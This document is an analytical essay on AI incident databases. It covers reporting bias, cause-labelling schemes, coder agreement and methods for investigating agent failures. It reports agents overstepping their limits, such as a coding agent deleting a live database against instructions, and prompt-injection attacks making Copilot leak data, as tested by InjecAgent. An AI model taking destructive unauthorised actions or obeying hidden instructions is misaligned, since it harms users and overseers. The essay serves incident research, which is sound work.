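A company's records of a failure stay private unless somebody makes them public. Public databases therefore hold only the failures that people noticed, wrote about and entered, and these may differ from the missing ones in the respects an investigator wants to compare. Taleb's argument from silent evidence is a general warning about such gaps. Someone using a particular database can often be more specific by finding out how its entries got there and which claims the gaps would distort.

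### From a failure to a database entry

Suppose an AI agent at an accounting firm overwrites a client's records. Somebody has to notice that the records are wrong and realise that the agent, not a careless employee, changed them. Then somebody, perhaps a journalist, the client's lawyer or the firm itself, has to make the event public. An editor then has to find the report and decide it belongs in the database. If any of these steps doesn't happen, the failure is never added to the database.

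Slow harms often go unnoticed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that growing dependence on a chatbot, or subtle persuasion by one, rarely produces a distinct event to report. The reports of the incidents in the study came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none included a child's own account.

Companies see many failures that outsiders do not, but they have a strong reason to keep quiet. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database to get companies and governments to share what they knew, but in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) admits that after eight years this has not happened as he had hoped. A company that writes down how its product hurt someone may have to hand the document to the people suing it. Many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports without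 calling them incidents.

That leaves much of the work to journalists. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that databases built on news favour incidents that are novel, emotional or measurably harmful, and tend to miss technical ones in which nobody dies. The accounting agent would probably make the news only if the client lost a lot of money. Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, told Booth that people don't submit every incident that journalists cover.

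Editors then exclude more cases. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, ask editors to check for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. By default, editors leave out security demonstrations that harmed nobody and errors that never got beyond testing. They would normally leave out a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, but they would include one that a nearby worker had to switch off. This is a reasonable rule for an archive of harm, but nobody can use such an archive to judge whether automatic shutdown works, because most successful shutdowns are left out.

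If N failures happen and each has a probability p of getting through all these steps into the database, the expected number of entries is C = N × p. Suppose people notice half of 10,000 failures and recognise AI's part in them, somebody publishes one in fifty of those, and editors find and accept half of the published ones. The database gains 50 entries. If journalists then become more interested and the published share doubles to one in twenty-five, it gains 100, although the systems fail as often as before.

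Most people who use a database compare two counts, from two years or two types of system. The ratio they get is

C₂/C₁ = (N₂/N₁) × (p₂/p₁).

The ratio between two incident counts equals the ratio of failures only if a failure had the same chance of reaching the database on both sides. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of failures into the amount of use and the frequency of harm per use, so a raw count depends on both of these and on the chance that a failure is recorded.

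### Whose failures the databases contain

The AI Incident Database began with web searches. According to its *Initial Collection Methodology*, research assistant Sam Yoon started with links that two other people had gathered, ran Google searches on key words from them, and read the promising results on the first three pages. Yoon left out cases that were hypothetical or academic, or that had caused no real harm. This method finds failures that many people have written about, so the database's managers describe its contents as "public incidents" and not as a sample of everything that goes wrong.

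Many other early reports came from people at organisations that belonged to the Partnership on AI, the non-profit that then ran the database. McGregor (2021), in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, called this a major reason why Google, Facebook, Amazon, OpenAI, YouTube and Microsoft were among the companies with the most incidents. Some of these companies therefore ranked high partly because their staff submitted reports, so the ranking is not a reliable list of the least safe companies. Even so, much smaller organisations had developed the systems in more than half of the incidents.

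*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with what companies disclose to investors, warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet, Google's parent. ChatGPT is so well known and widely used that OpenAI could rank near the top even if its systems failed less often than most.

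A single editor can also change what the database appears to show. In the summer of 2026, Atherton noticed reports of faked videos around an election in Kosovo, read through the local press and worked backwards to earlier cases that foreign media had ignored. At least 15 of the 148 entries added between May and July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. They include 14 of the 25 entries that he grouped as political influence operations. Scams and influence operations outnumber incidents involving physical machines and agents by 52 to 29 with Kosovo included, and by 37 to 29 without it. Atherton's search gave Kosovo fairer coverage, but it also made the database less suitable for comparing countries or types of harm.

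The MIT tracker has the same problems because it classifies the same reports. MIT tells users that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable, and that they should treat patterns and trends as indicative until further analysis confirms them. Readers can easily miss that warning when others repeat the results, which have appeared in TIME and the 2026 World Disasters Report, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. The warning applies to the tracker's falling share of incidents from a lack of capability or robustness. That share could also fall because journalists no longer report a chatbot's foolish mistakes.

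### Why a rising count does not show that systems fail more often

The number of incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 55 per cent, from 233 for 2024 to 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 and the chance of recording a failure stayed the same, failures per use fell by 22 per cent. If use and the chance of recording each rose by a quarter, failures per use hardly changed. The two totals don't show which of these happened, or whether systems instead became much worse.

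The direction of the reporting bias is unclear. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that public attention to AI brings in more reports, but that familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy, so fewer get reported. The paper suggests, without measuring either effect, that under-reporting probably outweighs the effect of public attention by a wide margin. If so, failures have grown faster than the recorded totals.

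Totals also depend on what counts as one incident. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two entries, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12 entries, which they estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Three of the 12 described many people, and one of these drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold, probably largely because of a few broad statements like OpenAI's. Neither increase is a good measure of how much more dangerous chatbots became.

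The OECD's monitor has the opposite problem, because it can turn one event into several entries. Software groups news articles that seem to be about the same event, and language models then classify the event as an incident, a hazard or neither. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event. An entry in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* dated 2 December 2026, about the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay over pirated books, looks like an example. The OECD also changed its classification method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries to match. Until it finishes, a rise in recorded incidents or hazards across that date may come partly from the new method.

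Editors also often add incidents years after they happen. In mid-2026, for example, they added a 2021 wrongful arrest in Maryland and a 2023 failure of Google's earthquake alerts to the AI Incident Database. A recent year's total therefore keeps growing after people have quoted it, and comparing it with an older, more complete total understates any increase.

A little evidence comes from outside news reports. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders in both years, and the share whose organisations had AI incidents stayed at 8 per cent. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. The survey is not affected by journalists' preferences, but it depends on what managers know and will admit. It gives some support to the view that failures increased where they were already happening, but not to the view that they spread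 to many more organisations. The OECD observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is weak reassurance, because the share would also fall if newspapers printed more AI news of other kinds, such as reports on AI companies' stock prices.

Mengesha and colleagues still think trends can be useful. If a database misses 99 of every hundred failures each year, p cancels out of the formula and the trend in failures is correct. They advise defining the harm narrowly, estimating harm and use separately for each period, and giving no answer when plausible estimates differ more than a hundredfold. This is sensible, but it requires some reason to believe that p stayed the same. That is a lot to assume for AI since 2022, given the new reporting laws, new lawsuits and far more press coverage.

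### Do more autonomous agents do more harm?

An incident's chance of being recorded can depend on the type of system as well as the year. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026, each with a supporting quotation. At first, the catalogue seems to confirm the common expectation that agents do more harm the more they can do without asking.

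The registry's best feature is that it separates what happened from how people learned of it. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database, although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Kumar and colleagues class this as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Kumar and colleagues class that as a demonstration, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

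They also give each record one of four disclosure routes: attacks in the field, safety failures with no attacker involved, responsibly reported vulnerabilities, and demonstrations by researchers. A generative AI agent took the action in 336 of the records, and 81 of these involved realised harm.

Kumar and colleagues grade autonomy by what the system did during the incident, regardless of how its maker advertised it. An assistant responds to a user, and an approval-gated system asks before it does anything consequential. A semi-autonomous system takes several consequential steps without asking, within a task a user gave it. A fully autonomous system keeps acting without a person checking each action. The table groups their counts for the 336 records by route, and "field routes" combines field attacks and safety failures.

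| Autonomy | Records | Realised harm | Came through field routes | Harm within field routes | Harm within other routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval-gated | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 (31%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 (56%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

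Harm is more than six times as common in records of fully autonomous systems as in records of assistants, but this doesn't show that requiring human approval prevents most accidents. The share of records that came through field routes rises in almost the same way, from 8 per cent for assistants to 56 per cent for fully autonomous systems. At every level of autonomy, most field records involve harm and very few of the others do. So the share of records with harm depends mainly on how many harmless demonstrations and vulnerability reports are included with the field cases.

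Researchers and vendors published 76 of the records on assistants, one of which involved harm. If they had published only six, including that one, the share of assistant records involving harm would have been 7 of 13, or 54 per cent. That is the same share as for fully autonomous agents, even though the assistants' behaviour would not have changed.

A few prolific publishers can change the share of records that involve realised harm. One independent security site, embracethered.com, is the leading source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Without them, the share rises from 24 to 31 per cent, and without records from the ten largest sources, it rises to 40 per cent.

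Kumar and colleagues also tried a standard correction on the full catalogue of 487 records. They calculated what share of each group's records would have involved harm if every group had the catalogue's overall mix of disclosure routes. The results were 42 per cent for assistants, 41 for approval-gated systems, 34 for semi-autonomous systems and 45 for fully autonomous ones, so the steep rise disappears. They draw no conclusion from these figures because the overall mix depends on who chose to disclose what, and because the approval-gated group has only one or two records in each of the field routes. One more or one fewer harmful record in one of those routes could move that group's figure by nine percentage points or more.

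We therefore can't conclude that autonomy makes no difference. Kumar and colleagues stress that comparing records within a disclosure route is not a causal adjustment. An event often comes to light through a field route because it did harm. If autonomous agents do more damage, more of their records will come from the field, and correcting for disclosure route will remove some of the effect the analyst wants to measure. The registry could look the way it does because autonomy is dangerous or because security researchers have spent more of their time on assistants. This is Taleb's problem of several stories that fit the same facts, and more records of the same kind won't solve it. The analyst would need to know how often comparable agents ran without trouble.

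### What a selective record can establish

Selection distorts counts and shares, but it doesn't change whether an event happened. The registry contains 92 safety failures in which no attacker supplied a trigger, and 87 of them involved actual harm. In 77 of those 87, an agent itself acted, for example by running destructive commands or publishing things nobody had told it to publish. These cases contradict the claim that agents do damage only under attack. The records quote public sources, which can be wrong, so any one record may be mistaken. But the claim would be true only if the records were wrong about all 77 cases.

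Such cases can also show what a safety test leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for AI agents. Each case pairs one of 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use with one of 62 attacks. The tool returns text with an attacker's instruction hidden in it, and the test is whether the agent obeys. InjecAgent has no cases without an attacker, so an agent could get a perfect score and still delete a live database during ordinary work. By Kumar and colleagues' matching, it also covers only three of the registry's twelve kinds of target: workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents.

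It would be a mistake to treat a good InjecAgent score as evidence that an agent is safe in general. This is not a criticism of InjecAgent as a test of hidden instructions, which is its intended purpose.

Kumar and colleagues declare that their employer sells security products for agents, so it may profit if customers believe that existing tests have gaps. They acknowledge that this conflict of interest bears on which events they collected and how they labelled them. Anyone can check the finding about attackers by reading InjecAgent's cases and seeing that each contains an attacker. Kumar and colleagues also refused to conclude that autonomy causes harm, though that result would have been more marketable. Their choice of events is harder to check, because an outsider cannot see which events they missed.

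To cover failures without an attacker, Kumar and colleagues propose tests that contain no hostile text and instead vary an agent's workload, its permissions, the state of the system it works on and its means of recovering from errors. A tester could give a coding agent a copy of a database, an order to change nothing and a task that it cannot finish without disobeying, then count how often it disobeys. The registry is a good reason to run that test, but it doesn't show how many agents would fail, and they warn against using the number of records to decide which tests matter most. Such records cannot show how often something happens, as NASA says of its voluntary aviation reports.

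## Checking who assigned the causes, and on what evidence

Even a complete incident database would not show why AI systems fail, because nobody can observe a cause as directly as a deleted file. In June 2025, large numbers of Facebook groups disappeared, and journalists reported suspicions that Meta's automatic moderation was the cause. The OECD's *Meta AI Moderation Error Causes Mass Facebook Group Suspensions Worldwide* (2025), the monitor's entry on the event, says that an AI malfunction "directly led to harm", but adds that Meta had not fully confirmed AI's role.

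The person who fills in the cause field of a public incident record usually infers the cause of that one incident from news reports, without testing the inference. A chart of the "causes of AI incidents" is therefore a count of these inferences.

Assigning a cause to an AI incident always takes some inference. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that blaming an AI system for harm depends on a claim about what would have happened without it, which may be impossible to verify. Editors often don't know which model was involved or how it was configured. The company behind the system knows more, but its customers may have altered the system, and its logs may be incomplete or destroyed. Mandatory reporting would therefore reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. Paeth and colleagues add that people keep incident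 records in aviation and cybersecurity despite similar uncertainty. That is a good reason to record causes, provided readers can find out how they were determined.

### How three schemes assign a cause

In 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, with the Arabic for "good morning". Facebook's software translated the greeting as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) uses this case to explain a scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures. An annotator reads the news reports and identifies the system's goal, here translation. The reports don't describe how the software worked, so she looks up earlier translation incidents that other people have labelled, and draws on what experts know about such software. From these she infers the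 likely technology and then the likely technical causes.

The coder marks each cause as "known" if it almost certainly contributed to the failure, or "potential" if it probably did. She links each cause to a passage in the reports and can explain her reasoning. In the first 41 incidents, just over half the labels were "potential", and the average incident had 3.8 technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that outsiders seldom know the exact causes, but they don't report how often two coders chose the same labels. Mistakes can also spread under their method, because an early wrong label becomes evidence for labelling the next similar incident.

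Separating known from potential causes greatly changes the totals. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, distributional bias, a skew in the data a system learned from, is listed as a known cause of 39 incidents and a potential cause of 25. A limited dataset is the most common potential cause but is not among the five most common known causes, probably because outsiders can guess at a company's training data but rarely see it.

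A language model assigns the MIT tracker's three causal labels: the entity responsible (AI, human or other), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines "entity" as whoever "is presented as the main cause", so an entity label can be correct even if the account the model read is false.

MIT reports that the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but warns that some labels will be wrong. In June 2026, the MIT AI Risk Repository described a pilot study that compared the model's labels with an expert consensus on ten incidents. With so few incidents, a model that mislabels a quarter of all incidents would still label all ten correctly about one time in eighteen.

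The labels can also mean something a reader doesn't expect. Of the 988 incidents on the database's page, 699 have AI as the main cause and 281 have a human. The page also labels 416 of the 988 as intentional. Even if every incident with a human or "other" entity were intentional, that would leave 127 intentional incidents with AI as the main cause. Deepfake scams may explain many of these, because the definition counts "generating harmful content" as an action of the AI. It would therefore be wrong to treat all 699 as AI malfunctions.

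*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers a third scheme, with six categories. Harm is intentional if someone designed the system to do harm, misused it or attacked it. It is unintentional if the AI failed, the people overseeing it failed, or the system worked as intended but did damage because of where people used it. In an example of the last kind, Starbucks' scheduling software matched staff to expected customers but left workers with unpredictable hours and incomes.

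Hoffmann derived these categories from more than 200 incidents and then applied them to 200 others chosen at random from the AI Incident Database. She put 89 of these under AI failures, the largest category. The labels are her own analysis, and she gives no figure for agreement with a second coder. In 48 cases she could not tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary system or built one to do harm. Her chart shows these cases separately, which is good practice because readers can see how many she left undecided.

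She also assumed that harm was unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary, and she found that most incidents were unintentional. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that 51 per cent of incidents in its tracker were intentional. The two samples differ in date and size, so her rule may explain only part of the gap, but neither figure measures what people intended.

### Why agreement does not make a label true

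Researchers often measure agreement between two coders with Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of incidents on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 if they agree on every incident, and 0.6 if they agree on 80 per cent and would agree on 50 per cent by chance.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of failures in AI systems, reports perfect agreement (a kappa of 1) between its author and an engineer at Meta, who separately sorted 20 incidents. One incident, a lighting-related error by a Waymo self-driving car, was on the border between two classes. Both coders attributed it to a gap in the test data because that was "the named cause". Their agreement is evidence that they understood the description in the same way, but if the named cause was wrong, both coders were wrong too.

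*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to incidents, counts a label as accurate if its own researchers agree that it applies. That may be reasonable for classification, such as deciding whether a company's apology counts as a remedy, but it isn't for causes, because the cause can be something that none of the coders thought of.

Disagreement between coders is more informative than agreement, because if two coders each name a different factor as the only cause of an incident, at least one of them is wrong. Mengesha and colleagues asked people whether incidents matched a defined kind of harm, which should be easier than explaining them. The average kappa between pairs of people was 0.56 for injuries involving autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for harm involving chatbots. It was higher between the language model and people, at 0.69 and 0.81, but Mengesha and colleagues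 had only a few pairs to compare and treat the result as a sanity check.

A language model's mistakes can also be hard to notice. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a model to identify the work tasks involved in each incident and compared its answers with the researchers' consensus. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.76. The model's main error was to choose plausible tasks from the wrong sector, which a reader would miss by checking only whether a label sounds right.

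Such errors do not cancel out when someone adds up the labels. Suppose that poor human oversight was the main cause of 100 out of 1,000 incidents, and that coders judge each incident correctly 80 per cent of the time. They will attribute 80 of the 100 to poor oversight, but also 180 of the other 900. The total will be 260, more than two and a half times the true number. Counts of rare causes are proportionally the most inflated, because coders have more incidents to mistake for them.

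### How the scheme and the outcome shape the explanation

Two coders can also assign different causes to the same incident without either making a mistake. Hoffmann describes an English test that immigrants to the United Kingdom had to pass. To catch people who had sent someone else to take it, ETS, which ran the test, used software to look for the same voice on several recordings. Over three years, the software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS invalidated a result, but they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The government cancelled thousands of visas and began deporting people.

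Hoffmann classes this as a failure of human oversight, because the reviewers went along with software that was obviously behaving abnormally. A coder using Goals, Methods and Failures would have to look for a fault in the software and leave out the reviewers, since that scheme covers only technical causes. She might choose "generalization failure", meaning that the software performed poorly on recordings unlike those it had learned from, and mark it as potential.

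Both answers may be right, because most of the visas would probably have been safe if either the software or the reviewers had done better. But a company that reads the technical label may buy better voice recognition, while one that reads Hoffmann's may order its staff to stop and investigate whenever the software flags nearly everyone. The second remedy would also help when other software fails in a different way.

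In studies of many incidents, the leading causes also depend on the scheme used to classify them. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) covers incidents involving systems that produce text, images or sound. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) covers privacy and ethical incidents, and allows more than one cause for each. The leading causes in both papers differ from Hoffmann's and from those in the MIT labels.

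| Source | Incidents | Commonest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 200 | AI failures (89) |
| AI Incident Database, MIT labels | 988 | AI as the main entity (699) |
| *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* | 499 | Problems with how people used the system (most incidents) |
| *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* | 202 | Organisations' policies and decisions (117) |

Someone could use this table to blame the technology, its users or the companies behind it. The studies cover different kinds of incident, which explains some of the variation, but their coders also had different categories to choose from. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, for example, counts public distrust of AI as a human cause. In one such case, more than 56,000 parents in South Korea opposed AI textbooks, which delayed the government's plans. Many people would call their opposition a reaction to a possible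 harm rather than a cause of one.

In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) studied eight Swedish manuals for investigating accidents. They found that each manual's assumptions about how accidents happen guided what investigators should look for, and so what they were likely to find and fix. They did not observe investigators at work, so they did not measure how often investigators depart from the instructions. A coder choosing from a fixed list of causes has much less room to depart from the instructions than an investigator does.

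Coders also know how each incident ended. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) tested how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement of how likely it was. He gave people a description of a little-known war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some of them no outcome and told the others that one of the four had happened, varying which one. Those told no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34 per cent, against 57 per cent among those told that the British had won. For a Gurkha victory, the corresponding figures were 21 and 38 per cent.

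People also considered different facts relevant depending on which outcome they had been given. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they largely failed. These experiments support part of Taleb's account of the narrative fallacy, though Fischhoff's subjects were estimating probabilities, not investigating accidents.

His design would be easy to adapt to AI incidents. Researchers could give two groups of coders the same log of an agent's actions, but end one version with a deleted database and the other with a successful backup. If only the coders who saw the deletion called the agent's broad permissions a serious fault, the researchers would know that the ending had influenced the label. The permissions could still be dangerous, since people sometimes notice a real danger only after an accident.

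### Who supplied the explanation

When a coder works from press reports, the interests of the people journalists quote also influence which causes are recorded. The AI Incident Database has tried to get explanations directly from the companies that build or use the systems. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined the 163 reports, on 48 incidents, that the database's editors had tagged as official responses. Only five met the database's definition of an official response, and none of the five contained the technical detail that other developers would need to avoid the same failure.

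Companies more often commented because a journalist or regulator asked them to, and many of these comments blamed somebody else. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, its publisher said that an outside supplier had provided the articles and had assured it that people wrote them. When a model for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could adjust it. These statements may be true, but a coder who relies on them will tend to find causes outside the company that commented.

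Journalists choose whom to question, and their choice can change the apparent cause. Richards and colleagues note that people usually blame the human operator after a crash involving an autonomous vehicle. Yet when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, journalists asked "why Tesla is allowed to provide a system it admits is a beta". Hoffmann discusses crashes involving driver-assistance software under both AI failures and failures of human oversight. She also reports that the US road safety regulator found many cases in which the software handed control to the driver less than a second before impact, and it would be rather unfair to call those crashes the driver's failure, even if technically possible.

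Each side in a lawsuit has reason to stress the causes for which the other would be liable. A driver's lawyer will look for defects in the software, and the carmaker's lawyer for signs that the driver was distracted. A coder who has seen only the complaint knows only the plaintiff's account of the cause.

Litigation can also produce better evidence than any press statement, because a court can force a company to disclose what it knows. Hoffmann describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. People complained for some time that it had cut their hours although their health had not changed. Neither the state agency nor the supplier found the fault until a lawsuit made them inspect the software. The algorithm had mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and had produced wrong results for more than 19 per cent of the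 people in the programme. A cause established through such an inspection deserves far more confidence than an allegation, and a database should label the two differently.

### What cause labels are good for

Simon Mylius, who built the MIT tracker's classifier, told Booth that it is very difficult to see patterns across the whole database without a comprehensive structure. This is a fair defence of labelling, because nobody can remember well over a thousand incidents, and a search for "translation" will miss a report that uses another word. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) rightly presents his tool as a proof of concept.

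Labels are most useful when a wrong one does little harm. Suppose a hospital is about to introduce a sepsis model and searches for earlier medical incidents labelled as failures to generalise. It finds the model that made more errors than advertised, and decides to test its own model on last year's patients. If the label was wrong, the hospital has wasted a few days, but it may still have learned something, because the test result doesn't depend on what caused the earlier incident. A regulator who divides a budget according to the number of labels has no such test to protect against wrong labels.

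In Pittaras and McGregor's method, coders attach the passages and reasoning behind each cause, so others can check it and upgrade a potential cause to a known one, or remove it. Stated confidence is useful only if labels marked "almost certain" are right almost every time, and nobody can check that for incidents whose real cause never becomes public.

Sidhu and colleagues argue that a database can benefit from using several schemes, because the schemes answer different questions. Someone deciding how to train reviewers and someone deciding how to train a model need different information about the English test. Problems arise when either of them presents a count from one scheme as the explanation of AI failures in general.

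### Questions to ask about a chart of causes

Readers of such a chart should find out who assigned the causes and what evidence they had. A chart made by engineers who could read the system's logs deserves more trust than one made by a language model from newspaper articles, even if the language model covered twenty times as many incidents. It also helps to know who first proposed each cause and whether they stood to gain from it.

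The next thing to check is which options the coders had. They may have had to pick one cause where several contributed, or had no option for management decisions. They also need an option for "unknown". *RiskNet* (2026), a large dataset of incidents from the news, gives every incident one of eight causal types, which combine two options each for entity, intent and timing. None of the eight is "unknown". *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* has a separate category for the 15 incidents whose reports gave no cause.

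A reader can then check whether the ranking stays the same after small changes, such as removing the potential causes or moving the unclear cases to another category. For instance, if Hoffmann had counted her 48 undecided cases as misuse, her chart would have made users look like a much larger problem than if she had counted them as harm by design.

The hardest question is whether anyone has compared the labels with the findings of full investigations, which few AI incidents have had. Richards and colleagues describe an exception, the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Regulators published their detailed findings, and the researcher Carl Macrae used these reports and other material to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. A team could have coders label every fully investigated incident from the early news reports alone, then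 count how often the labels match the investigators' findings. The error rate would measure how accurate the labels are, which agreement between coders does not, though it might not apply to the rest of the database because investigated incidents are unusual.

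## Finding the cause of a single incident

An investigator who has a system's logs and a working copy of it can test a suspected cause rather than infer one from news reports. She can remove the suspected cause, run the system again and see whether the failure still happens. Taleb trusts forward experiments of this kind, but this one will mislead her if she no longer has the version that failed, or if she forgets that the system may not fail on every run.

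In an invented example, a hotel chain uses an AI agent to manage its bookings. A manager types "clear the old bookings", wanting last year's reservations archived, but the agent permanently deletes them. A week earlier, an engineer had removed a step in which the agent asked a person to confirm any deletion. The manager blames the engineer, who blames the manager's wording. The agent's supplier blames the hotel chain for putting a note about keeping tax records at the bottom of a long file, where the agent seems to have overlooked it.

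### Saving the evidence and building a timeline

Before anyone repairs the agent, the investigator should save the version that failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what else she needs. The activity log should contain every input and output of the model and of the scaffolding, the ordinary code that passes text between the model, its user and its tools. She also needs the model's settings, a list of recent changes to the system, and the state of each tool before, during and after the incident. At the hotel, that includes a copy of the booking database from just before the deletion.

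An investigator may have little time to obtain the logs. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored its customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some approved customers an arrangement under which the companies normally stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if someone needs to investigate. They also suggest keeping logs longer where a failure could do more damage, such as when an agent can spend a user's money.

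Technical records will not show why the engineer removed the confirmation step. Sidhu and colleagues recommend also keeping the company's records of design changes, the risks it assumed, and who could approve a change or raise an objection. Those records might show that someone approved the removal because they believed the agent could not delete anything permanently.

The investigator can then build a timeline. It should start well before Monday, because a change can do no visible harm until someone makes a request that triggers the problem. Sometimes the list of changes points to a very likely cause. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company said that someone had modified Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, to make it give a particular answer on a political topic.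 The content of that change matched the failure. Timing alone is much weaker evidence, since companies alter their AI systems so often that some change will come shortly before almost any failure.

### Listing rival causes and what each would predict

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent's failure into three kinds and link each to the information that would help an investigator check for it. The table applies their scheme to the hotel.

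| Kind of cause | What it covers | Suspect at the hotel | Useful information |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training, system prompt and scaffolding, which stay the same from one use to the next | The missing confirmation step | Change logs, system documents, scaffolding logs |
| Contextual factors | The task, tools and information in this particular use | The ambiguous word "clear" | The user's request, files the agent read, tool permissions and errors |
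| Cognitive errors | Flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts | Overlooking the tax note | The model's written reasoning, its replies and its actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean flaws in an agent's observable behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person. They also say that these errors arise from system and contextual factors. So "the agent misunderstood the request" and "the request was ambiguous" can both be part of the explanation, because the ambiguity may be why the agent misunderstood. An investigator who treats them as alternatives will waste time trying to choose between them.

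Some explanations of an incident conflict but would leave the same public evidence. Ezell and colleagues discuss a 2025 case in which researchers used a specially written email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the commands hidden in the email from its user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Public information was not enough to determine which happened. The answer matters because teaching a model to recognise hidden commands will do little good if it already recognises them.

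Before running any tests, the investigator should write down what she expects to happen if each suspected cause mattered. If the missing confirmation step mattered, restoring it should make deletions rarer even when the request still says "clear". If the wording mattered, asking the agent to "move last year's bookings to the archive" should make deletions rarer even without the confirmation step. If the position of the tax note mattered, moving it to the top of the file should make them rarer. Writing these predictions down makes it harder for her to treat any result as support for the explanation she already liked.

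### Running the incident again without changing anything

The investigator should first replay the incident several times without changing anything. Monday's deletion might have been almost certain or rare bad luck, and she can't tell whether a change helps unless she knows how often the deletion happens without it.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how large this problem can be. They took 62 failed runs by AI agents in a simulated online shop, with tasks such as paying compensation for late deliveries. They restored each run to an earlier step and let the same agent continue. When they chose the step at random and changed nothing, the agent still succeeded in 27.7 per cent of continuations. Anyone who had made a useless change at those steps, without checking the unchanged runs, could have claimed to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

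Canale and Soulis had deliberately chosen failures that rarely corrected themselves. When they restarted these runs at the first action the agent could not undo, such as a refund, only 3.5 per cent succeeded. An agent's chance of recovering therefore depends on where the replay begins, so the investigator should start her changed and unchanged replays at the same step.

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a paper on how agents manage the information they work with, points out that full reruns are expensive and hard to interpret, because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. It suggests editing the information the agent has at one decision instead of rerunning the task from the start. For the hotel, that could be the decision just after the agent has read the manager's request.

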